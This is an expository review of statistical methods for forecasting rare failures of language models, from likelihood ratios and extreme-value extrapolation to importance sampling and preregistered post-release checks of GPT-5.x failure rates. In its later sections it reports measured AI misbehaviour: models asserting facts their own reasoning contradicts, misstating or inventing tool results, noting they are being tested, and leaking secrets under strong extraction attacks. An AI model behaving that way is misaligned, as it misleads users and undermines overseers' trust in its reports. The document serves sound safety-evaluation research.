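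### What a clean result can prove

A developer often wants to know whether a new model is safer than some alternative, and a clean test may hardly bear on that. Kaur measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the failure rate is high divided by its probability if the rate is low. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05% is

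0.999^520 / 0.9995^520 = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean the test gave no evidence. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards. Even if the alternative is a model that never fails, the ratio falls only to 0.59.

The developer would need 4,602 prompts without a failure to cut the odds on the higher rate by a factor of ten. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 would be enough, so AdvBench is large enough to give strong evidence about common failures. If they were 0.01% and 0.005%, the developer would need 46,049. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a result with no failures can't halve the odds on a rate below about 1.4 per 100,000 relative to a rate half as high.

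How much evidence to ask for depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 9,204 prompts without a failure at a failure rate of 0.1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Comparing the failure rates of two models by testing both takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a developer can rule out a 1% failure rate with 299 prompts if none of them produces a failure, but needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

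Kaur also claims, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, but both can favour the lower of two failure rates. In a test of 520 prompts, a tester should expect 5.2 failures if the rate is 1% and 2.6 if it is 0.5%. Seeing one failure therefore favours the 0.5% rate, though less strongly than seeing none.

The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. Its arithmetic is easy to check, and Kaur says the mathematics behind it dates from 1983. The result depends on independent tests, a fixed rule for what counts as a failure, and a comparison between a rate and half that rate. Kaur also accepts that a test with no failures gives no upper limit for the failure rate in use unless its prompts resemble what users send.

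The paper suggests that skilled attackers could provide stronger evidence. If an attack campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign would be 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. That is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the AdvBench example. Kaur chose those percentages as an illustration, and measuring the real ones would require trying the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

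### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

Engineers had the same problem with self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A RAND Corporation study gives the same figure. By 2020, Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads.

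Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, examine how much road testing an engineer can avoid by using prior knowledge. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the engineer has to state a probability for every possible accident rate, and with few or no accidents the answer depends heavily on those guesses. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the engineer to state only a confidence θ that the car meets a goal ε, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers, and the lowest accident rate that is physically possible.

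Many sets of beliefs fit those statements, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. After a test without accidents, this means assuming that the car only just meets its goal if it meets it at all, and otherwise has a rate just above the limit p that the engineer wants to rule out. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

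where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed to show that it is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

If the engineer is already 90% confident before the test that the car meets the safety goal, the test needs only a quarter of the miles in the RAND study. But the test then only has to raise that confidence from 90% to 95%, so the conclusion depends mostly on the earlier evidence. An engineer who started at 95% wouldn't need to test the car at all. The method also can't support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, no matter how many miles it drives.

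Conservative Bayesian inference is much stricter once accidents happen. The RAND study's approach needs about 5 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Cars that safe would have roughly 43 fatalities over that distance. With that many fatalities, conservative Bayesian inference needs 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car. Such a system can be simple enough for engineers to verify without relying on machine learning. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in the same way, had proved safe. But Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars "remains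 an unsolved problem".

### Using prior knowledge about language models

The same formula works for a language model if its developer replaces miles with independent requests or conversations. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an assistant's rate of serious failures is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 tests with no serious failures. It needs about 755 if it was already 90% confident before testing that the rate is below 0.001%, and about 5,200 if it was only 10% confident of that.

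The company would have to justify the 90% with evidence other than the tests. This is most realistic when ordinary software limits what the model can do. If a payment system rejects every refund above $100 unless a member of staff approves it, engineers can verify that rule without understanding the model. No comparable barrier stops an assistant from giving a plausible but false answer. A second language model that screens the answers isn't comparable, because engineers can't verify it in the same way and it may make the same mistakes as the first.

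A record of similar models could also help if the company knew how many of those models that looked equally good before release went on to meet the goal. The record would have to cover the same kind of failure and similar use, and include the models that did badly.

Evidence from an earlier version is hard to carry over to a new one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then gets new software. If the engineer is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no further driving. If the engineer is 99% confident of this, it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million. If the engineer instead ignored the old version and had 90% confidence in the new version's own design, it would need only 69 million.

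Language-model developers would struggle to justify even 80%. Williams and colleagues report how often nine kinds of disallowed content appeared in real use before and after each of three GPT-5 model changes. The rate went up in 14 of the 27 comparisons. Some increases were tiny and may be due to chance, but others were more than threefold. A developer with that record can't assume a new model will fail no more often than the old one, so it must run enough tests on the new model itself.

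## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the tests

Users will send a successful AI system far more requests than its developer can test. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion requests in use would contain about a hundred. Even if a million tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million by the rule of three, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten billion requests.

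The riskiest request in use will almost certainly be riskier than any in the tests. If a developer tests 1,000 requests and users send a million more of the same sort, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the riskiest one was in the tests. The developer can try to extrapolate from tests that came close to failing, or deliberately cause failures and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this.

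### From near-failures to a forecast

A model that refuses a harmful request may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of complying or a one-in-fifty chance, and the refusal looks the same either way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these per-prompt failure probabilities to forecast how risky the worst of n future requests will be. The method has six steps, and all logarithms are natural.

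1. Draw m test prompts from the same distribution as future requests, and measure the failure probability p of each. The developer can sample many replies to each prompt. If the failure is one exact reply, the model's own word probabilities give p without any sampling.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37.
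3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score at least as high. The usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log S = aψ + b.
5. Find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, by setting S to 1/n. This gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this step with the wrong sign on b.)
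6. Convert that score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. A line through those two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. (A real forecast would use ten points.)

| Number of requests | Score that one request should exceed | Failure probability |
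|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A developer can predict that, out of a million requests, the one most likely to fail will fail about one time in twenty, even if no tested prompt has produced a failure.

Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast two other quantities. One is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. The other is the chance of at least one failure when n people each send one request, which is

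1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single request is likely to fail. If 100,000 requests each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63%.

### Why the highest scores might follow a line

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

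S = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. When ψ is large, the inner exponential is tiny and S is almost equal to it. Then log S ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family, but they offer an intuition rather than a proof. They draw an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used rises.

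The line may bend even if the Gumbel family is the right one. For example, the maxima of draws from a bell curve approach a Gumbel distribution. One draw in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through those two points gives 5.38 for one in a million, but the true figure is 4.75. The theorem is a reason to try a straight line, but only data can show how far the line can be extended.

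### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to obtain information about making or handling the substance. They then used results on small sets of these prompts to forecast how four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would respond to large sets. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

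| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Future requests | Typical error, line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | any number | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

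The line did much better than the bell curve, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 47, and its results were very uneven. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to 22 with 1,000.

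For most of this experiment, a failure was one exact sentence, such as a particular false or dangerous instruction, or a key word within it. Because a model can give the same information in many other words, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for the key word. The forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When the highest probability was below 50% in the tests but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. This figure doesn't measure false alarms, where the forecast was above 50% but the highest probability in the larger set was not.

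They also tested ordinary uses by writing about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as seeking more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no system prompt in the tests had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

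In all these experiments, the same procedure generated the tests and the "future" requests. The results therefore show that the method can extrapolate from the tests to a set of similar prompts up to about 1,000 times larger, but not that it works when users ask for different things.

### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts of the highest probability were too low only 34% of the time. They took this as a sign of bias because they expected an unbiased method to be too low 50% of the time. But even a perfect estimate would be too low 63% of the time, so the gap is larger than they thought. The method estimates the level that one request in n should exceed, and at least one of n requests will exceed that level 63% of the time.

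Schwarzer and Niekum trace the usual overestimate to the third step. With 1,000 tests, the method assumes that about 1 prompt in 1,000 would reach the highest score and about 1 in 100 would reach the tenth highest. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true rarities are about 1 in 1,780 and 1 in 105. The method therefore assumes that a tenfold increase in rarity raises the score as much as a seventeenfold increase typically does. This makes the line climb too fast, and the error grows as the developer extends it. A different formula for S can remove this bias, but not the random error from relying on ten scores.

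Schwarzer and Niekum write the error in the forecast of the highest score as approximately

forecast − actual = T + C − G

T is the error from ranking and is usually positive when the line uses ten scores. C comes from the shape of the tail. It is positive if scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, as with the bell curve, and negative if they rise faster and faster. G is the amount by which the forecast falls short because the tests, by chance, included no prompts of some rare, risky kind.

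Suppose the assistant fails half the time on a kind of request that makes up one in 20,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of containing none of these. The developer would then see only the common requests and might forecast, as in the example above, that the worst of 100,000 requests will have a failure probability of 2.1%. But about five of those requests will have a failure probability of 50%, so the forecast would be far too low even if the line fit the common requests perfectly.

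*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an abstract that describes the same analysis and training method, calls the usual overestimate "the safety-favorable direction". But it isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the distance of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. In Schwarzer and Niekum's test on real prompts, the forecast was instead too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test used WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for a set eight times as big was too low by a factor of about 60.

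### Training a model to fail more predictably

If common requests carry little information about rare ones, no method that sees only common requests can predict the rare ones well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small group that stands in for the tests and a large group that stands in for use. They fit the line to the small group, compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the large group, and adjust the model to reduce

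Σ wⱼ × (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j runs over the ranks that lie beyond the small group and wⱼ is the weight given to each. They call this the forecastability loss.

This loss can fall when the model becomes more dangerous, because a forecast that was too high becomes accurate if the highest failure probabilities rise. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the loss by raising a prompt's score.

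Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks. About 87% of random samples of 44 prompts would contain none of the strong attacks, while a set of 891 would usually contain at least one. The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and measured the forecast error on seven others. The squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely, by about 40 orders of magnitude.

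The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, in which a program had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. After the researchers applied a simple correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

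On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and gave better forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

These results show that training can make a model's worst failures easier to predict from a small sample. But the developer needs examples of the rare kind for the large training group, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on new prompts of the kinds used in training. The method may help a company that already knows about a rare attack and needs forecasts for many new products, but it offers much less against an attack that nobody has found. Training against a score can also make the score a worse measure, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from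 a larger model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none afterwards.

### Testing likely failures more often

If a developer already suspects where the failures are, it can test those requests more often than they occur in use and then reweight the results. Suppose requests with contradictory instructions make up 0.1% of an assistant's use and fail 5% of the time. A random test of 10,000 requests would contain about ten of them and would probably show no failures. If the developer instead runs 5,000 tests on contradictory requests and 5,000 on all the others, it might see 250 failures in the first group and none in the second. Weighting each group by its share of use gives

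0.001 × 250/5,000 + 0.999 × 0/5,000 = 0.00005, or 5 failures per 100,000.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Importance sampling is the general version, in which every request can have its own weight:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of request x in use, q(x) is its probability in the tests, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, a contradictory request has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other request has a weight of about 2.

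An error in the weights causes an error in the estimate. If contradictory requests are really 0.3% of use, they cause 15 failures per 100,000 instead of 5, and running more tests will not correct the estimate.

The method also gives a precise figure only for the part that the developer tested heavily. A single failure among the other 5,000 tests would raise the estimate from 5 to 25 per 100,000, because each of those tests represents so much of the traffic. Even with no failures there, the rate could be as high as 60 per 100,000 by the rule of three. Ten thousand random tests without a failure would have reduced that upper limit to 30 per 100,000. Oversampling a known weakness therefore makes it harder to rule out others with the same number of tests.

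The estimate leaves out failures on any kind of request that the developer never tests, however often the system fails on it. If the developer spends all 10,000 tests on contradictory requests, it will still report 5 failures per 100,000. But if another kind of request makes up 0.05% of use and the system fails on it one time in five, that adds 10 failures per 100,000, so the real rate is at least three times the reported one.

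### Searching for the prompts that cause a failure

A developer who doesn't know which prompts are risky can have a program search for them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three very small language models. They defined eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random strings of Spanish words, and tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular next word. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts, but limited the estimation methods to about 65,000 runs.

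Their importance-sampling methods use the model's internal calculations to find words that push it towards the chosen output, and put those words into the test prompts more often. On the largest of the three models, the better method was typically off by a factor of about 5, after a correction fitted to other outputs. Always guessing the same probability would have been off by a factor of about 14.

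The methods give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one prompt that produces the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often fail to find one for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton use cryptographic hash functions, which turn any input into a seemingly random string, to show why a failed search proves little. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but the string's probability is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

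Another method avoids searching for inputs that produce the rare output. It splits the model's internal activity into two parts, records both for about 65,000 prompts, and combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial cases. Some of these may produce the rare output even if none of the real prompts did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which was not accurate enough in practice, and it did worse than importance sampling.

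Neither kind of search is ready for real traffic. Importance sampling needs p(x), the exact probability of each prompt, which Wu and Hilton knew because they had invented the distributions. Developers can't say how likely a user is to type a particular paragraph, but they can estimate the share of legal questions or of requests in Danish, so the cruder method of testing each kind of prompt separately is more practical.

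### Searching for rare replies to one prompt

The difficulty with p(x) disappears when the developer estimates how often the model will give a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, because the developer can compute the exact probability of any reply from the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate per-prompt failure probabilities that would otherwise take thousands of samples.

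They first make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. They sample replies from the copy, have a grader mark the harmful ones, and multiply each harmful reply by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy

The average over all the replies estimates the original model's failure probability. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply to some prompt 1 time in 10,000, and the copy does so half the time. If we sampled 500 replies from the original, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures. 500 replies from the copy would contain about 250 failures, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate would then be 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct.

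Angell and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Estimates from 1,000 replies by the unsafe copy mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies.

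That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because the researchers left out requests with no failures in 10,000 ordinary replies. For one request, they estimated the model Phi-4's failure probability at 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

The unsafe copy also has to produce the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. Suppose half of the original's harmful replies are of a kind that the copy writes only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will miss that kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be half the true value. In the rare sample that includes one, its weight will be about 5 and the estimate will jump to roughly 1%, a hundred times too high. Almost every estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is correct on average. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the copy with the original model and choosing the blend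 they expect to give estimates that vary least.

A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different prompt. When another model reworded each request 25 times, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording.

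The researchers therefore used estimates for many prompts to predict the highest failure probability among new ones. If F is the share of tested prompts with a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts will exceed it is 1 − Fⁿ. If 99.9% of tested prompts are at or below 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will be above it. The predictions matched the results well, but the test was easy. The researchers randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, so the "new" prompts would mostly have been rewordings of requests that were also in the tests. The formula also can't predict a probability higher than any in the tests. To do that, a developer would have to apply Jones and colleagues' method to the estimates, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

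### What each method assumes about the reference class

| Method | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a line through the highest scores | The tests include every kind of request that will be among the riskiest in use, and the line stays straight | The line misses the highest scores in a larger set of prompts |
| Training with the forecastability loss | Future requests are of the kinds used in training | Forecasts are poor for a kind left out of training |
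| Oversampling risky requests | The developer knows how common each kind of request is in use, and tests every kind | Recent traffic has a different mix, or failures turn up in a kind that nobody tested |
| Oversampling harmful replies | The unsafe copy writes every kind of harmful reply that the original does, and the prompts represent use | The original gives harmful replies that the copy hardly ever writes, or the estimates change greatly with new wordings |

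A developer can look for some of this evidence before release. With 100,000 scored prompts, it can fit the line to a random 1,000 and check how well the line predicts the highest scores among the other 99,000. If the forecast is far too low, the developer should read the riskiest prompts to see whether they have something in common. If they do, it can treat them as a separate kind of prompt, test more of them and estimate their share of use.

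Passing this check is only weak evidence about even rarer kinds of request. A kind that makes up one in a million requests has about a 90% chance of being absent from the 100,000 prompts, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Someone has to think of it or find it by a deliberate search. Past traffic can then help, because looking for a known kind of request takes much less work than testing the model on everything. If ten million past requests contain no example, the kind probably made up fewer than 3 in ten million requests. Even if the assistant failed on every request of this kind, that would then add up to at most about 300 failures in the next billion requests, unless the new model gives people a reason to start making such requests.

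## Checking predicted rates against use after release

After a release, the developer can count the failures in real traffic and compare the rate with its forecast. This is a fair test only if the developer decided beforehand how to make the comparison. Suppose it predicts 50 failures per 100,000 replies, and the rates in the first four weeks are 30, 52, 75 and 90. If it can choose the week after seeing these rates, it can pick the second and report a nearly perfect forecast.

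### What to fix in advance

Researchers can rule out such choices by preregistering, which means filing a dated plan with a public registry before they see the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, using the Open Science Framework registry.

| What to fix | Choice for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 20, each with frozen instructions for the grader |
| Forecasts | One rate for each kind |
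| Time window | From 7 to 21 days after release |
| Baselines | The previous model's rates, and estimates from Challenging Prompts |
| Score | Binomial log-likelihood, with a significance test |

After the window closed, the researchers ran the same graders on about 700,000 real conversations. This makes the predicted and measured rates comparable, but it doesn't show that either is correct. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, a forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

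A baseline is a simple forecast that a more complex method should beat. The previous-rate baseline predicts that each kind of failure will be as common under the new model as under the old one. The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, the real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each kind of failure, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three earlier models' results on these prompts to their rates in use, both on a logarithmic scale. They used the line to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a predicted rate. This baseline covers only nine kinds of failure, all disallowed content such as harassment.

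The researchers registered three hypotheses: that deployment simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline, that it would beat Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate above about 0.003%.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Most of the errors that Williams and colleagues report are multiplicative:

multiplicative error = the larger of forecast / rate in use and rate in use / forecast

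A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that is half or double the real rate scores 2. For the registered tests, they used the binomial log-likelihood instead. If K of N replies in use are failures and the forecast was p, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lower when the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened. On average, it is lowest when the forecaster states the true rate, so deliberately forecasting too high or too low brings no advantage.

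The two scores can disagree about which forecast is better, as they do for two of the failure types in the GPT-5.4 study. In "fabricated facts", the model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. In "evaluation awareness", the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| | Fabricated facts | Evaluation awareness |
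|---|---|---|
| Rate in use | 322.3 | 2.2 |
| Simulation's forecast | 127.2 | 2.7 |
| Previous rate | 267.7 | 10.3 |
| Multiplicative error of simulation | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Multiplicative error of previous rate | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Simulation's loss minus previous rate's loss, × 100,000 | +99.6 | −4.7 |

The simulation has a lower average multiplicative error than the previous rate, 1.9 against 2.9. But the simulation's total loss is higher, because the previous rate's advantage on fabricated facts is about 20 times as large as its disadvantage on evaluation awareness.

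For rare failures, the loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by approximately

r × (f − 1 − ln f)

where r is the rate in use and f is the forecast divided by r. Common failures therefore count for more, even if they are less harmful. The score also penalises overestimates more than underestimates. Doubling the true rate costs 0.31r and halving it costs 0.19r. A forecast 21 times too high would cost about eight times as much as one 21 times too low, although a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would usually be more worried about the forecast that is too low.

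### Whether failures became more or less common

Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether failure rates would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes. The last two columns of the table include only failures whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Change of model | Simulation right, all | Challenging Prompts right, all | Simulation right, large changes | Challenging Prompts right, large changes |
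|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The simulation's score of 12 out of 13, against 7 for Challenging Prompts, is encouraging, but three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. No model had failed on any of the prompts about extremism, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change in those three cases, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That scoring is reasonable, because a test that can't detect a change is a poor one. But in the ten large changes where both methods predicted a change, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times.

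The researchers also made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, after those models were in use. They committed to forecasts without seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, where each method was right about 7 of 9 changes. The simulation was right about all four large changes, while Challenging Prompts did better on the small ones.

The simulation got the direction of only one large change wrong, but the error was serious. Disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, while the simulated rate fell from 56 to 38. The prediction from Challenging Prompts was also in the wrong direction.

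Across all 20 kinds of failure, including those that Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the 20 kinds and then gives the 92% and 54% figures, which apply only to the nine kinds of disallowed content.

### Against the assumption that nothing changes

In the registered test, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the previous rates (p = 0.66). The simulation had a lower loss than the previous rates on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but a slightly higher loss on average. The paper reports this result in its main text but not in its abstract, and The Decoder's article also leaves it out.

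The p-value comes from a sign-flip test. For each kind of failure, the researchers subtract one method's loss from the other's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They then try every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the simulation does at least as well as it actually did, here about two-thirds.

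A few common failures dominate the average, so it isn't good evidence that the simulation is worse. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and on calculator hacking (presenting arithmetic done in the browser tool as a web search). It did much better on misstated or invented tool results, correctly predicting that they would become about three times as common. Without fabricated facts, its average loss would have been lower than the baseline's.

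Other measures also show little difference. They are easy to calculate from the published rates for GPT-5.4.

| | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Typical multiplicative error (geometric mean) | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 21 | 5 |
| Correlation with rates in use, logarithmic scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The last row helps to interpret the correlation of 0.91 that Williams and colleagues report between 60 forecasts and the rates in use, over all three releases and again on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4's rates in use ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any forecasts that separate common failures from rare ones will correlate strongly with rates that vary so much. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If every forecast were exactly ten times too low, it would still be 1.

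### The old model or the new one on old traffic

The previous-rate baseline is also a choice of reference class. Its class is the old model's replies to its own users. The simulation's class is the new model's replies to those same users' messages, in a simulated environment. In the notation of the operational profile, where p is the mix of conversations and q the chance of failure, the two forecasts and the real rate are

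previous rate = Σ p_old(h) × q_old(h)

simulation = e × Σ p_old(h) × q_new(h)

rate in use = Σ p_new(h) × q_new(h)

Here e is the factor by which the simulated environment distorts the rate. Both forecasts use the old mix of conversations. The previous rate comes from the real product but was measured on the old model, while the simulation runs the new model in an imperfect copy of the product. The simulation should therefore be more accurate when the rates of the two models differ by a factor larger than e.

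Suppose the old rate is 40 per 100,000 and the simulation finds only half of all failures. If the new model's rate is 44, the simulation will predict 22, and the old rate of 40 will be much closer. If the new model's rate is 160, the simulation will predict 80, which is off by a factor of two, while the old rate will be off by a factor of four.

The results for GPT-5.4 fit this pattern. The simulation had the smaller multiplicative error for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many rates barely changed and that their method has a fixed bias.

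But the 8 out of 11 result is less impressive than it looks. The previous rate's multiplicative error is the factor by which the rate changed, so selecting failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 selects the cases where this baseline did badly. A developer also can't make that selection before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

The developer does know how much it has changed the model. The old rate is probably the better forecast after a small update that leaves most behaviour unchanged. After a new round of training aimed at a particular failure, the old rate for that failure is a poor guide and the simulation is more useful. There is no old rate for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

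The developer can also combine the two:

combined forecast = previous rate in use × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

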